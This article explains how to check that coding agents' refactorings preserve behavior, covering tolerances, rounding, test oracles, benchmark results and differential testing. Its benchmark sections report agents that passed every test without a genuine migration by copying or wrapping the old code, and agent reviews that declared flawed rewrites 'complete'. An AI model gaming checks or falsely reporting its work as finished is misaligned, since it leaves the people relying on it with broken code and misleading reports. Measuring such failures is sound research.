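# Checking that AI-made code changes preserve behavior within an acceptable tolerance

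## What does it mean for a code change to preserve behavior?

The usual definition of refactoring, from Fowler (2004) in *Definition Of Refactoring*, is a change to a program's internal structure made "without changing its observable behavior". Programmers refactor to make code easier to understand and modify. They rename variables, split a long function in two, merge duplicated code or replace a hand-written loop with a library call. Rewriting a program to run faster, or moving it to another language or processor, is not refactoring, but it must also preserve the program's observable behavior.

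Coding agents, which are language models that edit a codebase, run commands and tests, and work through a task in many steps, now do this work too. *CodeTaste* (2026), a benchmark built from large multi-file refactorings by human developers in popular GitHub repositories, found that the best agents scored up to 70% on its alignment measure when the instructions described the refactoring in detail, but less than 8% when the agents had to identify it themselves. So agents can make large structural changes on request. Changes of that size are hard to check by reading, so somebody has to define "behaves as before" precisely enough for a machine to test it.

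The reference version is the trusted program before the change, and the candidate version is the changed program being checked. A test oracle is whatever decides whether the output of a test run is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to William Howden in 1978. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates the difficulty of judging outputs with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. If the function returns "false" for 1900, it is right, but the oracle needs a source for the correct answer, and for most real programs nobody knows the answers in advance.

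Refactoring avoids this problem because the reference version supplies the expected answer. The tester runs both versions on 1900 and compares the results. This is called differential testing, and it requires no definition of a leap year. It checks only whether the rewrite preserves the old behavior, not whether that behavior is correct. If the old function wrongly classified 1900 as a leap year, a rewrite that keeps the bug passes and one that fixes it fails. *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) notes the same limit for tests that record a program's current output as the expected output, which detect later changes but cannot reveal existing faults.

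### Inputs, observations and an acceptance criterion

The oldest definition of behavior preservation is strict. William Opdyke required that the same set of input values give the same set of output values before and after, as AlOmar, Mkaouer and colleagues (2021), in *On Preserving the Behavior in Software Refactoring*, report in their survey. Opdyke's way of securing this was to list seven properties to check before refactoring, among them that class names stay distinct and that redefined functions keep compatible signatures. But the definition leaves open which inputs count, which outputs count, and what "the same" means for outputs that are not integers or text. A usable claim has to fill in all three, and it can take this form:

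d(P(x), P′(x)) ≤ τ(x) for every x in D

Here P is the reference version and P′ is the candidate. D is the input domain, the set of inputs on which the candidate must preserve behavior, and x is any input in D. P(x) is what an observer records when the reference runs on x. The function d measures the distance between two recorded results, with d = 0 only when they are identical. The tolerance τ(x) is the largest distance allowed at x. Together, d and τ make up the acceptance criterion.

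*Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (Kachroo, Hui and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related scheme that specifies the input domain, the observables and a comparison rule for each observable. It adds assumptions about outside services and a policy for time-outs. It also requires the whole specification to be fixed before the comparison starts, because otherwise someone can dismiss any disagreement by changing D.

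The domain D rarely includes every possible input. *Theory of Programs* (2015) states that a program's results matter only for input states that satisfy its precondition. For example, −4 has no real square root, so a rewritten square-root routine can raise an error where the old code returned garbage and still preserve behavior on the domain x ≥ 0. Inputs also include more than a function's arguments. Barr and colleagues count configuration settings, database contents and device states among the things that can influence a run.

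The more common problem in practice is that the set of test inputs is much smaller than D. *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024), a survey of reproducible computing, describes a researcher who loaded health data with Pandas, a Python data library. Pandas read one column as 64-bit integers when given five years of data, but as a generic "object" type when given the full 33 years, so a comparison on the five-year file would have missed the difference.

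Anyone checking a change must also choose carefully what to observe. In the widest sense, a program's observable behavior includes its running time and power use, and no rewrite leaves all of that unchanged. An optimization is supposed to change the running time. The Code Whisperer's *what is refactoring* accepts the pedantic objection that almost any non-trivial change risks altering some observable behavior, and attributes the confusion to how harmless Fowler's phrase looks. The practical solution is to specify whose view counts. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) takes the view of a client, meaning other code that calls the program. The new version must compile, and for the methods that both versions have in common, the public interfaces exercised and the externally visible effects must match. A change fails this test if a program that printed 10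 now prints 20, or if one that used to finish normally now stops with an exception. Renaming a private variable makes no difference to any client.

For a single number, d is usually the absolute difference |P(x) − P′(x)|, and for an array it is often the largest difference between corresponding elements. Some pairs of outcomes, such as a returned value and an exception, have no sensible distance. Setting d to infinity for these pairs makes them fail at any finite tolerance. Programmers commonly write the tolerance as τ(x) = atol + rtol · |P(x)|, a fixed part plus a part that grows with the size of the output. If rtol is one millionth, the relative part allows an output of 2,000,000 to change by 2 and an output of 0.5 to change by 0.0000005. The fixed part matters when P(x) is near zero, because the relative part is then close to zero too. The right values of atol and rtol depend on how people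 use the output.

Setting τ = 0 requires exact equality, which is Opdyke's definition. Exact equality carries over from one edit to the next, so if version 2 equals version 1 and version 3 equals version 2, then version 3 equals version 1. This does not hold for a positive tolerance, because twenty successive edits that each stay within τ of the previous version can leave the last version as much as 20τ from the first. An agent that works in small steps and tests after each one should therefore compare each new version with the original reference rather than the latest accepted version.

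### How rounding changes a correct result

Computers do not do exact arithmetic on most fractional numbers, which makes exact equality a less natural test of whether a code change preserves behavior. A floating-point number has an exponent and a fixed count of significant binary digits, 53 in the common "double precision" format. *Floating-Point Arithmetic*, a chapter of Python's official tutorial, explains that 1/10 is an infinitely repeating fraction in binary, just as 1/3 is in decimal. The computer therefore stores the nearest number it can represent, about 0.10000000000000000555.

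Each arithmetic operation also rounds its result. The computed sum of a and b equals (a + b)(1 + δ), where |δ| ≤ u. The unit roundoff u is the largest relative error of one correctly rounded operation. In double precision, it is 2⁻⁵³, or about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶.

Each error is tiny, but it depends on the intermediate values, and those depend on the order of the operations. Addition therefore stops being associative: (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c). Walking Randomly's *Floating point addition is not associative* (2014) gives a small example:

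- (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.60000000000000009
- 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.59999999999999998

In the second line, 0.2 + 0.3 is exactly 0.5 because the storage errors of the two numbers cancel, and adding 0.1 then gives the double nearest to 0.6. In the first line, 0.1 + 0.2 rounds up to about 0.30000000000000004, and the excess pushes the final sum up to the next double. There is no representable number between the two answers, but an exact equality check still fails.

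Even a routine refactoring, such as replacing a chain of additions with a call to sum(), can change a numerical result. In Python, adding 0.1 ten times with plus signs does not give 1.0, but passing the same ten numbers to the built-in sum() function does, because sum() carries extra precision in its intermediate steps. Compilers also make changes of this kind without being asked. The reproducibility survey lists aggressive optimization settings, vector instructions and the fused multiply-add (one instruction that both multiplies and adds) as reasons results may no longer be identical.

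A parallel program can give different results from run to run. When many threads contribute to one sum, the order in which their parts arrive varies, and the total varies with it. *Numerical Reproducibility and Parallel Computations* (2013) concludes that without reproducibility, a difference from a reference implementation proves nothing. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, studied the effect on graphics processors, where atomic operations let threads add to a shared memory location in whatever order they reach it. They report that deep learning can be extremely sensitive to this variation.

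Rounding differences can be large. The Python tutorial adds up six numbers, some as large as 10¹⁴, that almost cancel. The true total of the stored values is about 8.04 × 10⁻¹³. Adding them in a loop gives −0.00516, which has the wrong sign and is more than six billion times too large. An agent that replaced the loop with math.fsum(), a function that rounds only once at the end, would return the right answer but fail any sensible relative tolerance against the loop's result. A large difference is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show which version is wrong. Numerical analysts can bound how far apart rounding can push two correct versions of a given calculation.

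### Criteria to use in place of exact equality

Two correct versions may also produce different output for reasons other than rounding, and a numerical tolerance does not help with those. In the table, B(P, x) is the set of all behaviors that the rules of P's language or specification allow for P on input x.

| Why correct versions differ | Criterion | Condition for each x in D |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | Numerical tolerance | d(P(x), P′(x)) ≤ τ(x) |
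| Unspecified order | Equality after sorting | sort(P(x)) = sort(P′(x)) |
| Undefined or nondeterministic behavior | Refinement | B(P′, x) ⊆ B(P, x) |
| Randomness | Comparison of distributions | the distribution of P′(x) is close to that of P(x) |

Order is the simplest difference to handle. A database query without a sorting clause may return its rows in any order, and so, often, may a directory listing. Sorting both outputs first allows them to be compared for exact equality. The sort has to keep duplicates, or a candidate that wrongly returns one row twice will pass. When the order matters, as in a list of search results, sorting would hide ordering errors.

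Refinement requires that everything the candidate can do is something the reference could have done, so the candidate may have fewer possible behaviors than the reference but no new ones. The idea comes from the study of compilers, which rewrite programs and must not change what they do. In *A formally verified compiler back-end*, Leroy (2009) rejects as too strong the requirement that the source and compiled programs have exactly the same set of possible behaviors. The C language, for example, lets a compiler choose among several orders for evaluating the parts of an expression. Once the compiler has chosen, the compiled program has fewer possible behaviors than the source permitted, which is not considered a bug.

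Undefined behavior gets similar treatment. It occurs when a program performs an operation for which the language sets no requirements, such as division by zero in C. In Leroy's example, a program divides two integers and never uses the result. When an optimizer deletes the division, the program can no longer crash by dividing by zero. Regehr writes in *Translation Validation of Bounded Exhaustive Test Cases* that optimizers may preserve or remove undefined behavior but never add it.

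Whether a translation preserves behavior can depend on its direction. *CrossTL* (2025), a paper on translating programs between graphics processor languages, compares how two of them treat overflow in integer addition. In GLSL, the shading language of OpenGL, the result wraps around to the other end of the range. In MSL, Apple's counterpart, overflow is undefined. Translating from GLSL to MSL therefore requires extra handling to keep the wrapping. The reverse translation doesn't, because any result is acceptable where the original behavior was undefined.

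Refinement is hard to check by running programs, because a run of the reference shows only what it did that time, while refinement depends on everything it might have done. The missing information has to come from a specification. Leroy also considers judging the candidate by the specification alone. If the specification is "print a prime number", the reference prints 7 and the candidate prints 11, then the candidate meets the specification even though it doesn't refine the reference. This gives the rewriter more freedom, but requires redoing the check whenever the specification changes.

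Programs that use random numbers are sometimes easy to check, because most of them use a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic formula that produces a fixed sequence from a starting value called the seed. The reproducibility survey therefore objects to calling such simulations nondeterministic, and advises researchers to save the seeds and not to take them from the clock. With the same seed, an unchanged calculation gives the same output. But a rewrite might draw all its x-coordinates first and then all its y-coordinates, where the old code alternated. The random numbers would then be assigned to different coordinates, changing the output even though the simulation is just as valid. In that case, the distribution of results over many runs should stay the same, which can be checked with statistical tests designed to show that two distributions are close enough.

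Some outputs must still match exactly. Integer addition is associative, so reordering an integer sum that stays in range doesn't change the result, and a count that is off by one is a fault. Identifiers, dates, status codes and file formats must also match exactly because other programs have to read them. For money, Python's tutorial recommends decimal arithmetic, which represents cents exactly. Real outputs often mix values that must match exactly with values that can vary slightly, so Kachroo and colleagues attach a comparison rule to each field. Using one tolerance for a whole record can hide errors. For example, with a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁵, customer number 1,000,003 would match customer number 1,000,001.

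The line between the kinds is not always sharp either. If a program tests whether a total exceeds 0.6, the two sums of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 shown earlier give different answers, because a difference in the seventeenth digit turns a "no" into a "yes". An exact comparison of the yes-or-no output is still right to report this, but whether it matters depends on what the threshold is for. Even "identical" can need defining. Floating-point arithmetic has a special value, NaN ("not a number"), that does not compare equal to itself, and *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) points out that different processors represent it with different bit patterns.

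### False alarms, missed faults and undecidability

A check can raise a false alarm by rejecting a correct change, or miss a fault by accepting a wrong one. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, so that it misses no faults, and complete if it accepts everything correct, so that it raises no false alarms. They define correctness by the verdicts of an imaginary oracle that is always right. Some writers, including Lopes and colleagues, use "sound" to mean avoiding false alarms, so "false alarm" and "missed fault" are safer terms. *A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing* (2026) observes that a test oracle can hardly rule out both errors at once. For a fixed set of test inputs and observations, raising the tolerance τ can remove false alarms and add missed faults, but not the reverse.

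Both errors can also have causes other than the tolerance. A check misses a fault when it never runs the code on an input that triggers the fault, or when the fault affects something the check doesn't compare, such as a file that the candidate should have written but didn't. It raises a false alarm when it uses inputs from outside D, or when it compares internal details that no client can observe.

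Missed faults matter especially when an agent acts on the verdict. *TinyMonOS* (2026), an account of an operating system written entirely by AI, calls a false pass the most dangerous output an oracle can produce, because the agent trusts it. The project's oracles had three defects that no oracle caught. In one, the test runner silently skipped a test because it had no expected exit code for it. The agent found the other two by reading the output, where a success line directly followed an error line.

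Better engineering cannot remove both errors for all programs, because no algorithm can decide whether any two programs are equivalent. For any program A, we can build a candidate that first runs A to its end, discarding its output, and then does what the reference does. This candidate is equivalent to the reference if and only if A eventually stops. A perfect equivalence checker could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do.

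Many particular pairs of programs can still be checked reliably. A single input x in D where the outputs differ by more than τ(x) proves that the candidate does not preserve behavior within the tolerance. If D is small enough, a tester can try every input. A function of one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion inputs, and trying them all is feasible if the function is fast and always finishes. Proofs can cover larger domains when the code is simple enough.

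For the remaining cases, a tool's designer has to choose between risking false alarms and risking missed bugs. Leroy requires a validator, a program that compares source and compiled code, to return "no" whenever it cannot establish preservation. This causes some false alarms, but if the validator itself is correct, it misses no faults. Lopes and colleagues aimed for no false alarms in Alive2, their checker for the LLVM compiler, but it can miss bugs because it follows loops only up to a set number of iterations.

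Kachroo and colleagues allow a third verdict, "unclear", for cases where the evidence is incomplete or conflicting. An ordinary test suite has no such verdict, and it is easy to read too much into a pass. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 87 research records in *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* and concluded that passing tests does not by itself establish equivalence. Kachroo and colleagues found that, of 331 agent-written bug fixes that passed their tests, 94 (28.4%) behaved differently from the human reference patch when executed. Some of those differences may be harmless additions, but comparing behavior alone is not enough to distinguish them from regressions.

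## How often do coding agents change behavior when they refactor?

Published rates of behavior change range from about one in five for rewrites of short functions to about nine in ten for migrations of whole repositories. The size of the change and the strictness of the check each account for part of that range.

### Small programs rewritten in one attempt

The most direct measurement comes from Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*. They took 364 Python problems with known solutions from the standard benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, which consist of single functions, and APPS, which consists of complete programs. Six language models rewrote each solution twice, once to make it faster and once to make it simpler, producing 4,368 refactorings. Dristi and Dwyer instructed the models to return the program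 unchanged if they could not improve it safely.

Dristi and Dwyer ran the original and refactored code on inputs generated automatically by a fuzzer, using 2,000 inputs for each function and 1,000 for each complete program. They counted a refactoring as non-equivalent if any output differed. They set aside 830 refactorings that timed out or failed to compile. Of the 3,538 that remained, 933 (26%) changed at least one output. The rate ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral, and from 22% on HumanEval to 32% on the longer APPS programs. Simplifying code changed its output about as often as optimizing it, although simplifying usually calls for smaller edits.

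The benchmarks' own tests missed 202 of the 933 faulty refactorings, or about 22%. The APPS tests missed a slightly larger share than the MBPP tests, even though APPS has 21 tests per problem and MBPP has three.

The study requires exactly equal output, so some of the 933 mismatches may be false alarms caused by harmless differences in rounding or order. Dristi and Dwyer do not break the mismatches down by cause, so readers cannot use their tables to recalculate the rate with a tolerance. Most of these problems ask for integers, strings or lists, so rounding probably explains only a small share of the mismatches.

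Other design choices lower the measured rate. A model that returned the program unchanged counts as preserving its behavior, and testing on 2,000 inputs can still miss a rare fault. The overall share of wrong refactorings would be 21% if all 830 discarded ones were right and 40% if they were all wrong.

Much stronger models have since overtaken all six, and none of the six worked as a coding agent here, since each wrote its answer in one attempt and could not run anything. An agent with access to the tests would presumably fix only the faults they reveal. Based on these figures, even if it fixed all of those, about 6% of the refactorings would still change the output and pass the tests.

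### Large refactorings in real repositories

*CodeTaste* works at a very different scale. Its 100 tasks come from 87 repositories, and the human developers' versions changed an average of 92 files and 2,605 lines. The repository's tests, about 1,600 per task, check whether the program still works. Separately, static rules, which search the code for patterns without running it, check whether the old constructs are gone and the new ones present. A task's alignment score is the share of rules satisfied if the tests pass, and zero if they don't. An agent that changes nothing passes the tests but satisfies none of the rules, so it also scores zero.

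With detailed instructions, GPT-5.2 satisfied 89% of the rules on average and passed the tests on 76% of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex Mini satisfied about 70% of the rules but passed the tests on fewer than half of the tasks. The models therefore differed more in keeping the program working than in carrying out the refactoring. *CodeTaste* attributes GPT-5.2's lead to targeted edits, whereas Sonnet 4.5 ran search-and-replace commands without regard to context. GPT-5.2 ran the tests less often than Sonnet 4.5, so more testing does not explain its lead.

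GPT-5.2's 24% failure rate is not a direct measure of how often it changes behavior. Each agent had a budget of $11 per task. GPT-5.2 ran out of money on 14 tasks, and the benchmark scored whatever it had finished by then. Tests can also reject correct code. *SWE-Bench ProMax* cites an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular bug-fixing benchmark, which found flawed tests in nearly 60% of the tasks that models had failed to solve, including some tests so narrow that they rejected correct solutions.

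The pass rule in *CodeTaste* is also lenient in that it compares only total passes and failures. The benchmark runs the tests five times on the original code and five times on the human refactoring. A candidate must have at least as many passes as the lowest count from those runs, and no more failures than the highest count. This allows for tests that fail at random, but it also lets a candidate break one working test, fix a failing one, and still meet the rule. A repository could enter the benchmark with as few as 30% of its tests passing.

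Agents that had to choose the refactoring themselves often scored higher on alignment when they wrote a plan first. In the *CodeTaste* conference poster, planning raised GPT-5.2's alignment from 7.9% to 15.1%. But planning made patches two to three times as large. Some models also passed the tests up to 24% less often when they planned, though GPT-5.2's pass rate did not fall.

Smaller refactorings are not always safe either. *SWE-Refactor* (2026), a benchmark of method-level changes in Java, reports that complex and compound refactorings were the main source of failures. An OpenAI Codex agent succeeded on 39.4% of the compound ones.

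### Moving a whole repository to a new technology

A benchmark with a confusingly similar name, *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026), tested agents running newer models on 20 migrations of real projects such as SQLite and zlib. The migrations included moves from C to Rust and from one web framework to another. The agents had between 6 and 30 hours per task.

A run has to pass three stages. First, a language model reads both versions of the source code and decides whether the new technology has really replaced the old one. Two outside researchers independently classified 156 of the runs and agreed with the model on 140. The second stage compares the candidate's outputs with those recorded from the reference version, using 130,118 checks across the 20 tasks, and a single mismatch fails the run. In the third stage, six coding agents get an hour each to find a remaining difference.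 A difference counts only if the agent supplies a test that passes on the reference version and fails on the candidate, and the failure repeats three times.

Eight models completed the migration in 340 of 520 runs. Of these 340, 252 failed at least one recorded check, and the verifying agents found a difference in 60 of the other 88. So 312 completed migrations, or 92%, demonstrably changed some behavior. Another 30 runs passed every recorded check without a genuine migration, so they would have received full marks if scored on tests alone. Some agents in these runs had copied the old code or put a thin wrapper around it.

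The table covers each model's best-scoring setting, with one attempt at each of the 20 tasks. The counts come from Hong and colleagues' results.

| Model | Completed migrations | Of these, behavior change found | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 19 | 14 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 13 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 14 | 13 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 17 | 17 | 0 |
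| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| GLM 5.2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Even the best model in the table changed some behavior in about three quarters of the migrations it completed. These results date from August 2026, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since.

Many of the failed migrations came close to passing. Among the 340 completed migrations, 58% passed at least 99% of the recorded checks, and 18 failed exactly one. Four models failed the same check when they moved a web application from Vue to React: the site's root address no longer led to "/#/", which breaks old bookmarks. Five models that changed the build system of PyCryptodome, a Python cryptography library, lost the package's long description, so its public project page would have been blank.

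In a stranger case, the verifying agents found that one candidate treated a timestamp with a decimal comma as an ordinary string, while the original go-yaml library accepts it as a timestamp. Hong and colleagues count any such difference as proof that the candidate is not equivalent, although this one is harmless if no user's files contain such timestamps. The 92% figure is therefore based on a very strict criterion, which requires the candidate to reproduce anything the reference version happens to do.

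Success also varied with the kind of migration. Of the completed changes to build tools, which leave most of the product's code alone, 54% passed all the recorded checks, compared with 12% of completed rewrites in another language. Five attempts to move the Markdown library cmark from C to Rust passed every behavioral check, but all five were rejected at the first stage because they copied the original's control flow statement by statement. Copying the old structure helps keep the old behavior, but it gives up much of the reason for the rewrite.

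### Checks that disappear in a rewrite

An experiment from October 2026 suggests that agents also find lost behavior more easily when the old structure is still visible. assay's *Agent Refactor Reporting* began with a mistake in Oakridge, a production TypeScript codebase, where a large migration was reported as finished although some code still used the old interface. To study such mistakes, the researchers gave agents a finished refactoring of Oakridge code with one behavioral check removed. The agents also got the log of the session in which the work had supposedly been written and approved. A hidden test failed until an agent restored the missing check.

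Agents restored the check in all 36 sessions where the refactoring had only moved code to new modules, but in only 8 of 74 sessions, across 12 models, on a 2,782-line rewrite. The difficulty of reading a long diff cannot fully explain the lower rate, because agents restored the check in only 2 of 17 sessions on a 693-line rewrite.

The researchers suggest that a missing check may be easier to notice when each old check has a visible counterpart in the new code. When code is moved, the old and new lines appear side by side in the log, so a missing line leaves a gap. A rewrite may replace several conditions with one new structure, which leaves no obvious place to look for the missing one. In a further test, agents restored the check in 11 of 11 sessions on a rewrite that kept each old check as one matching rule, which fits this explanation.

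assay acknowledges that the sessions do not isolate that factor. The 11 sessions used two models, while those on the large rewrite used 12 models, and the code also differed. The 74 sessions cover only three different omissions from a single rewrite, so they are much weaker evidence than 74 separate refactorings would be. Agents missed one of the three omissions in all 23 of its sessions, but it was a fix that the rewrite had introduced, not old behavior. For the two omissions of old behavior, the result was 8 of 51.

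Another case came from a real change that had shipped with the omission. Agents restored nothing in any of the 11 sessions, but this result means little because the experiment's limits on which files they could edit made a correct repair impossible. A more telling result is that 10 of the 11 sessions ended with a verdict of "complete".

These figures measure how often an agent's review would catch a removed check. They don't measure how often agents drop checks in their own work, because the researchers removed the checks themselves. For a large rewrite, an agent's report that the work is complete is weak evidence that the code still behaves as it did before.

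### Unneeded edits and later changes

Each additional edit can change behavior, and agents do not reliably stop when the work is done. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user asked for more refactoring ten times in a row without naming a problem. The 60 Java codebases were small and already clean. The five models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, edited the code in 2,546 of 3,000 turns. Most of the measurable improvement in quality came in the first turn. On the 50 algorithm programs, the models rewrote on average between 8 and 31 times the original amount of code before they first declined to edit.

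Models that stopped editing also started again. Opus 4.8 stopped earliest on the algorithm programs, after about three turns on average, but then changed more code after its first stop than any other model. Jiang and colleagues describe their user as a deliberately demanding worst case. They did not check whether the programs still worked afterwards, so their results show how much unnecessary editing a persistent request can produce, but not how much of it did damage.

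Some evidence comes from bug fixing. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Hu, 2026) analyzed successful patches by 18 frontier models. It undid each block of a patch in turn and counted the block as unneeded if the task's tests still passed. On SWE-bench Verified, 11% of the blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, and 89% of those changed behavior. Human developers had slightly more unneeded code on average. Bug fixes are supposed to change behavior, so these percentages do not carry over to refactoring, where nearly any change in behavior is unwelcome.

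Small differences in behavior can also stay hidden until somebody builds on the code. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* with a method called CodeThread. They deleted the bodies of selected functions in a repository and had an agent rewrite them. They kept the versions that passed the existing tests, then asked the same agent to complete a further task twice, once building on its own code and once on the human original. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

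Agents did worse when building on agent-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points. The average drop was 8.2 points for refactoring tasks and about 4 for bug fixes, but GPT-5 did slightly better at refactoring agent-written code. Standard measures of code complexity mostly did not explain the difference. The clearest predictors were changes in how the code validated inputs and handled errors, behavior that existing tests had evidently not checked.

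The comparison may favor the human code somewhat, because the tests for the second task come from the same project history as the human original. Patel and colleagues ran each combination only once per task, and only 70 of the shared tasks were pure refactorings. Still, the result gives a practical reason to compare error handling directly, since a difference in error handling can pass the current tests and cause a failure in a later change.

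### Applying these rates to a large production codebase

These percentages are not the probability that an agent's next refactoring will break a production system, because the benchmarks were deliberately built from hard tasks. *CodeTaste* searched for commits that touched at least 45 files, while much everyday refactoring renames a function or splits one in two. The production codebase may also have better or worse tests than the benchmark's repositories, which affects how many faults the agent fixes as it works and how many are noticed later.

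The chance that a change breaks something also depends on how much behavior it could affect. The migrations studied by Hong and colleagues have about 6,500 recorded checks per task. If an agent had a 99.99% chance of preserving each checked behavior, and failures were independent, its chance of preserving all of them would be 0.9999^6,500, or about 52%. It would break at least one in almost half of its attempts. This is only an illustration, because real failures cluster. Still, failure rates per refactoring measured on short functions will tend to understate the risk of a change across a large codebase.

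The rates don't measure severity, since a blank project page and a corrupted database each count as one failed run. They also don't show that people would do better. No human team attempted the 20 migrations under the same rules, and *CodeTaste* uses the human refactoring to set the pass mark, so the human version cannot fail.

Coding agents already refactor real projects, but *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) noted a critical lack of empirical understanding of that work. To settle the question for production code, researchers would need to count the faults that users or later developers trace back to agents' merged refactorings, and compare that count with the one for human refactorings of similar size. None of the studies here attempted this, and the data is hard to collect, partly because many real changes mix refactoring with new features.

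## What can running the old and new versions side by side show?

Running the reference and candidate versions on the same inputs can prove that they differ, but not that they agree on untested inputs. This method, which William McKeeman called differential testing in 1998, therefore depends on choosing good inputs and making the comparison fair.

### Setting up a fair comparison

Suppose an agent has rewritten the code that produces invoices for an online shop. The comparison has seven steps:

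1. **Fix the starting state.** Each version gets its own copy of the same database, with the same configuration, clock reading and random seed.
2. **Choose the inputs.** The tester generates orders or takes recorded ones.
3. **Run the versions in isolation.** If they share a database, the first may mark an order as billed and leave the second nothing to do.
4. **Record outputs and side effects.** These include return values, errors, changed database rows, files and emails. A stand-in for the mail server can log the emails without sending them.
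5. **Normalize permitted differences.** For example, sort any rows whose order doesn't matter and blank out the time at which the program ran.
6. **Compare** what remains, using the acceptance criterion.
7. **Shrink any failing input.** If an order with 40 lines produces two different totals, a program deletes lines and simplifies numbers for as long as the totals still differ. It may end with a single line whose quantity is zero, which makes the fault much easier to find.

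Normalizing can hide faults. For example, a rule that blanks out every date will also hide a wrong due date on an invoice. Shrinking an input can produce one outside the input domain, such as an order that no customer could place.

Before comparing the old and new versions, it helps to run the old version against itself. Any difference between the two runs is noise from the program or the test setup, which the tester has to remove or allow for.

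### Where the inputs come from

| Source of inputs | What it covers well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tests | Cases the developers thought of, and past bugs | Behavior that nobody wrote down |
| Random and coverage-guided fuzzing | Odd and malformed inputs, in huge numbers | Inputs that must meet several narrow conditions at once |
| Property-based generation | Valid inputs with a complicated structure | Whatever the generator's author left out |
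| Recorded production traffic | What users actually do | Rare events and new uses |
| Tests a model writes for the change | The changed lines | Effects elsewhere, and cases the model doesn't consider |

Running existing tests takes the least effort, but they missed about a fifth of the faulty rewrites that Dristi and Dwyer found by fuzzing. Coverage-guided fuzzers record which parts of the program each input reaches, keep the inputs that reach new code, and modify those to create more inputs.

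In property-based generation, a developer describes the valid inputs and states a property that must hold for all of them. A library then generates random examples. For a refactoring, the property can be that both versions agree. A generator for the shop would produce complete orders with real product codes, while a basic fuzzer would mostly produce text that the program rejects immediately. But if the developer forgot that orders can include gift cards, the generated examples won't test them, however many there are.

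Recorded traffic can include inputs that nobody thought to test. GitHub's *Scientist* (2015) describes a library GitHub built to compare two versions of code on live requests. The library runs the old and new code in random order, records any difference in their results and running times, and returns the old result to the caller. Users don't notice if the new code crashes. GitHub used the library internally for several years before releasing version 1.0, which InfoQ's *GitHub's Scientist Aims to Help Refactoring Critical Paths* (2016) covered.

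Running both versions side by side is risky when the code changes data. In CIO's *GitHub's Scientist puts Ruby rewrites to the test*, GitHub engineer Jesse Toth warns against using Scientist on code with side effects, because a new version that writes to the production database can damage it. This warning would apply to the invoice code. Its developers could instead record real orders and replay them against two copies of the database.

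Teams often compare only a sample of requests to limit the extra load. When GitHub rewrote its issue search, it ran 1% of searches through both systems to compare their performance, according to sysdesign-wiki. At that rate, a type of query that users make 100 times a month has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of being missed entirely that month. A recording made in June also won't include a job that runs only at the end of the year.

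The developers of the Ladybird web browser combined several of these sources. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes using coding agents to translate part of the browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. The port of about 25,000 lines took two weeks. Kling required byte-for-byte identical output from both versions and found no regressions in 65,359 tests. Kling then browsed the web with both versions running together and compared their output for every script on every page.

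The comparison covered the bytecode, the low-level instructions that the engine produces before it runs a script. This is stricter than comparing what scripts do, because different bytecode can have the same effect. The drawback is that the Rust code has to imitate details of the C++ code, such as how it allocates registers. Kling accepts this for now and plans to clean up the Rust code after retiring the C++ version.

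Language models can also write the tests. Liang and colleagues recommend recording separately who proposes a test's input and who determines its expected output, since a model can get the output wrong. In differential testing, the reference version determines the expected output, so the model only has to find inputs worth trying. It can still miss some, particularly if it also wrote the code and missed the same case then.

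### DiffTestGen: tests aimed at one change

*DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) presents a tool that has a language model write tests for a pull request, a proposed change to a repository. The tool first finds which functions changed and how a user of the software could reach them. Its tests may call only public functions, so if a private function changed, the tool traces its callers back to public ones and gives the model up to five of the shortest routes.

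The model then writes tests, and DiffTestGen runs them on the old and new versions in separate environments. It returns error messages to the model for correction. It also measures how many of the changed lines the tests ran, and asks for more tests until they have run all of them or the figure stops rising. The measure is

(changed lines run in the old version + changed lines run in the new version) / (all changed lines in both versions)

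Measuring test coverage on both versions matters for refactoring. If an agent deletes a validity check, the check's lines exist only in the old version, so tests could run every line of the new code without including an input that the check would have rejected.

DiffTestGen reports a difference if the two versions produce different outputs, if only one raises an error, or if they raise different types of error. It removes incidental details such as timestamps, runs each test a second time on both versions, and discards the test if either version's result changes. One repeat doesn't catch all random variation. If a test randomly gives an odd result in one run out of ten on both versions, there is still a 1.6% chance that it gives the normal result twice on one version and the odd result twice on the other, causing a false alarm.

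Hu and colleagues tried DiffTestGen with GPT-5-mini on 439 pull requests to four Python projects, including the data library pandas and the scientific library SciPy. It exposed a difference in 350 of them, or 80%, and on average each pull request took 16 minutes and cost 4 cents. Testora, the earlier tool on which they built DiffTestGen, exposed a difference in 251. Letting Testora generate more than four times as many tests as DiffTestGen raised its count only to 277.

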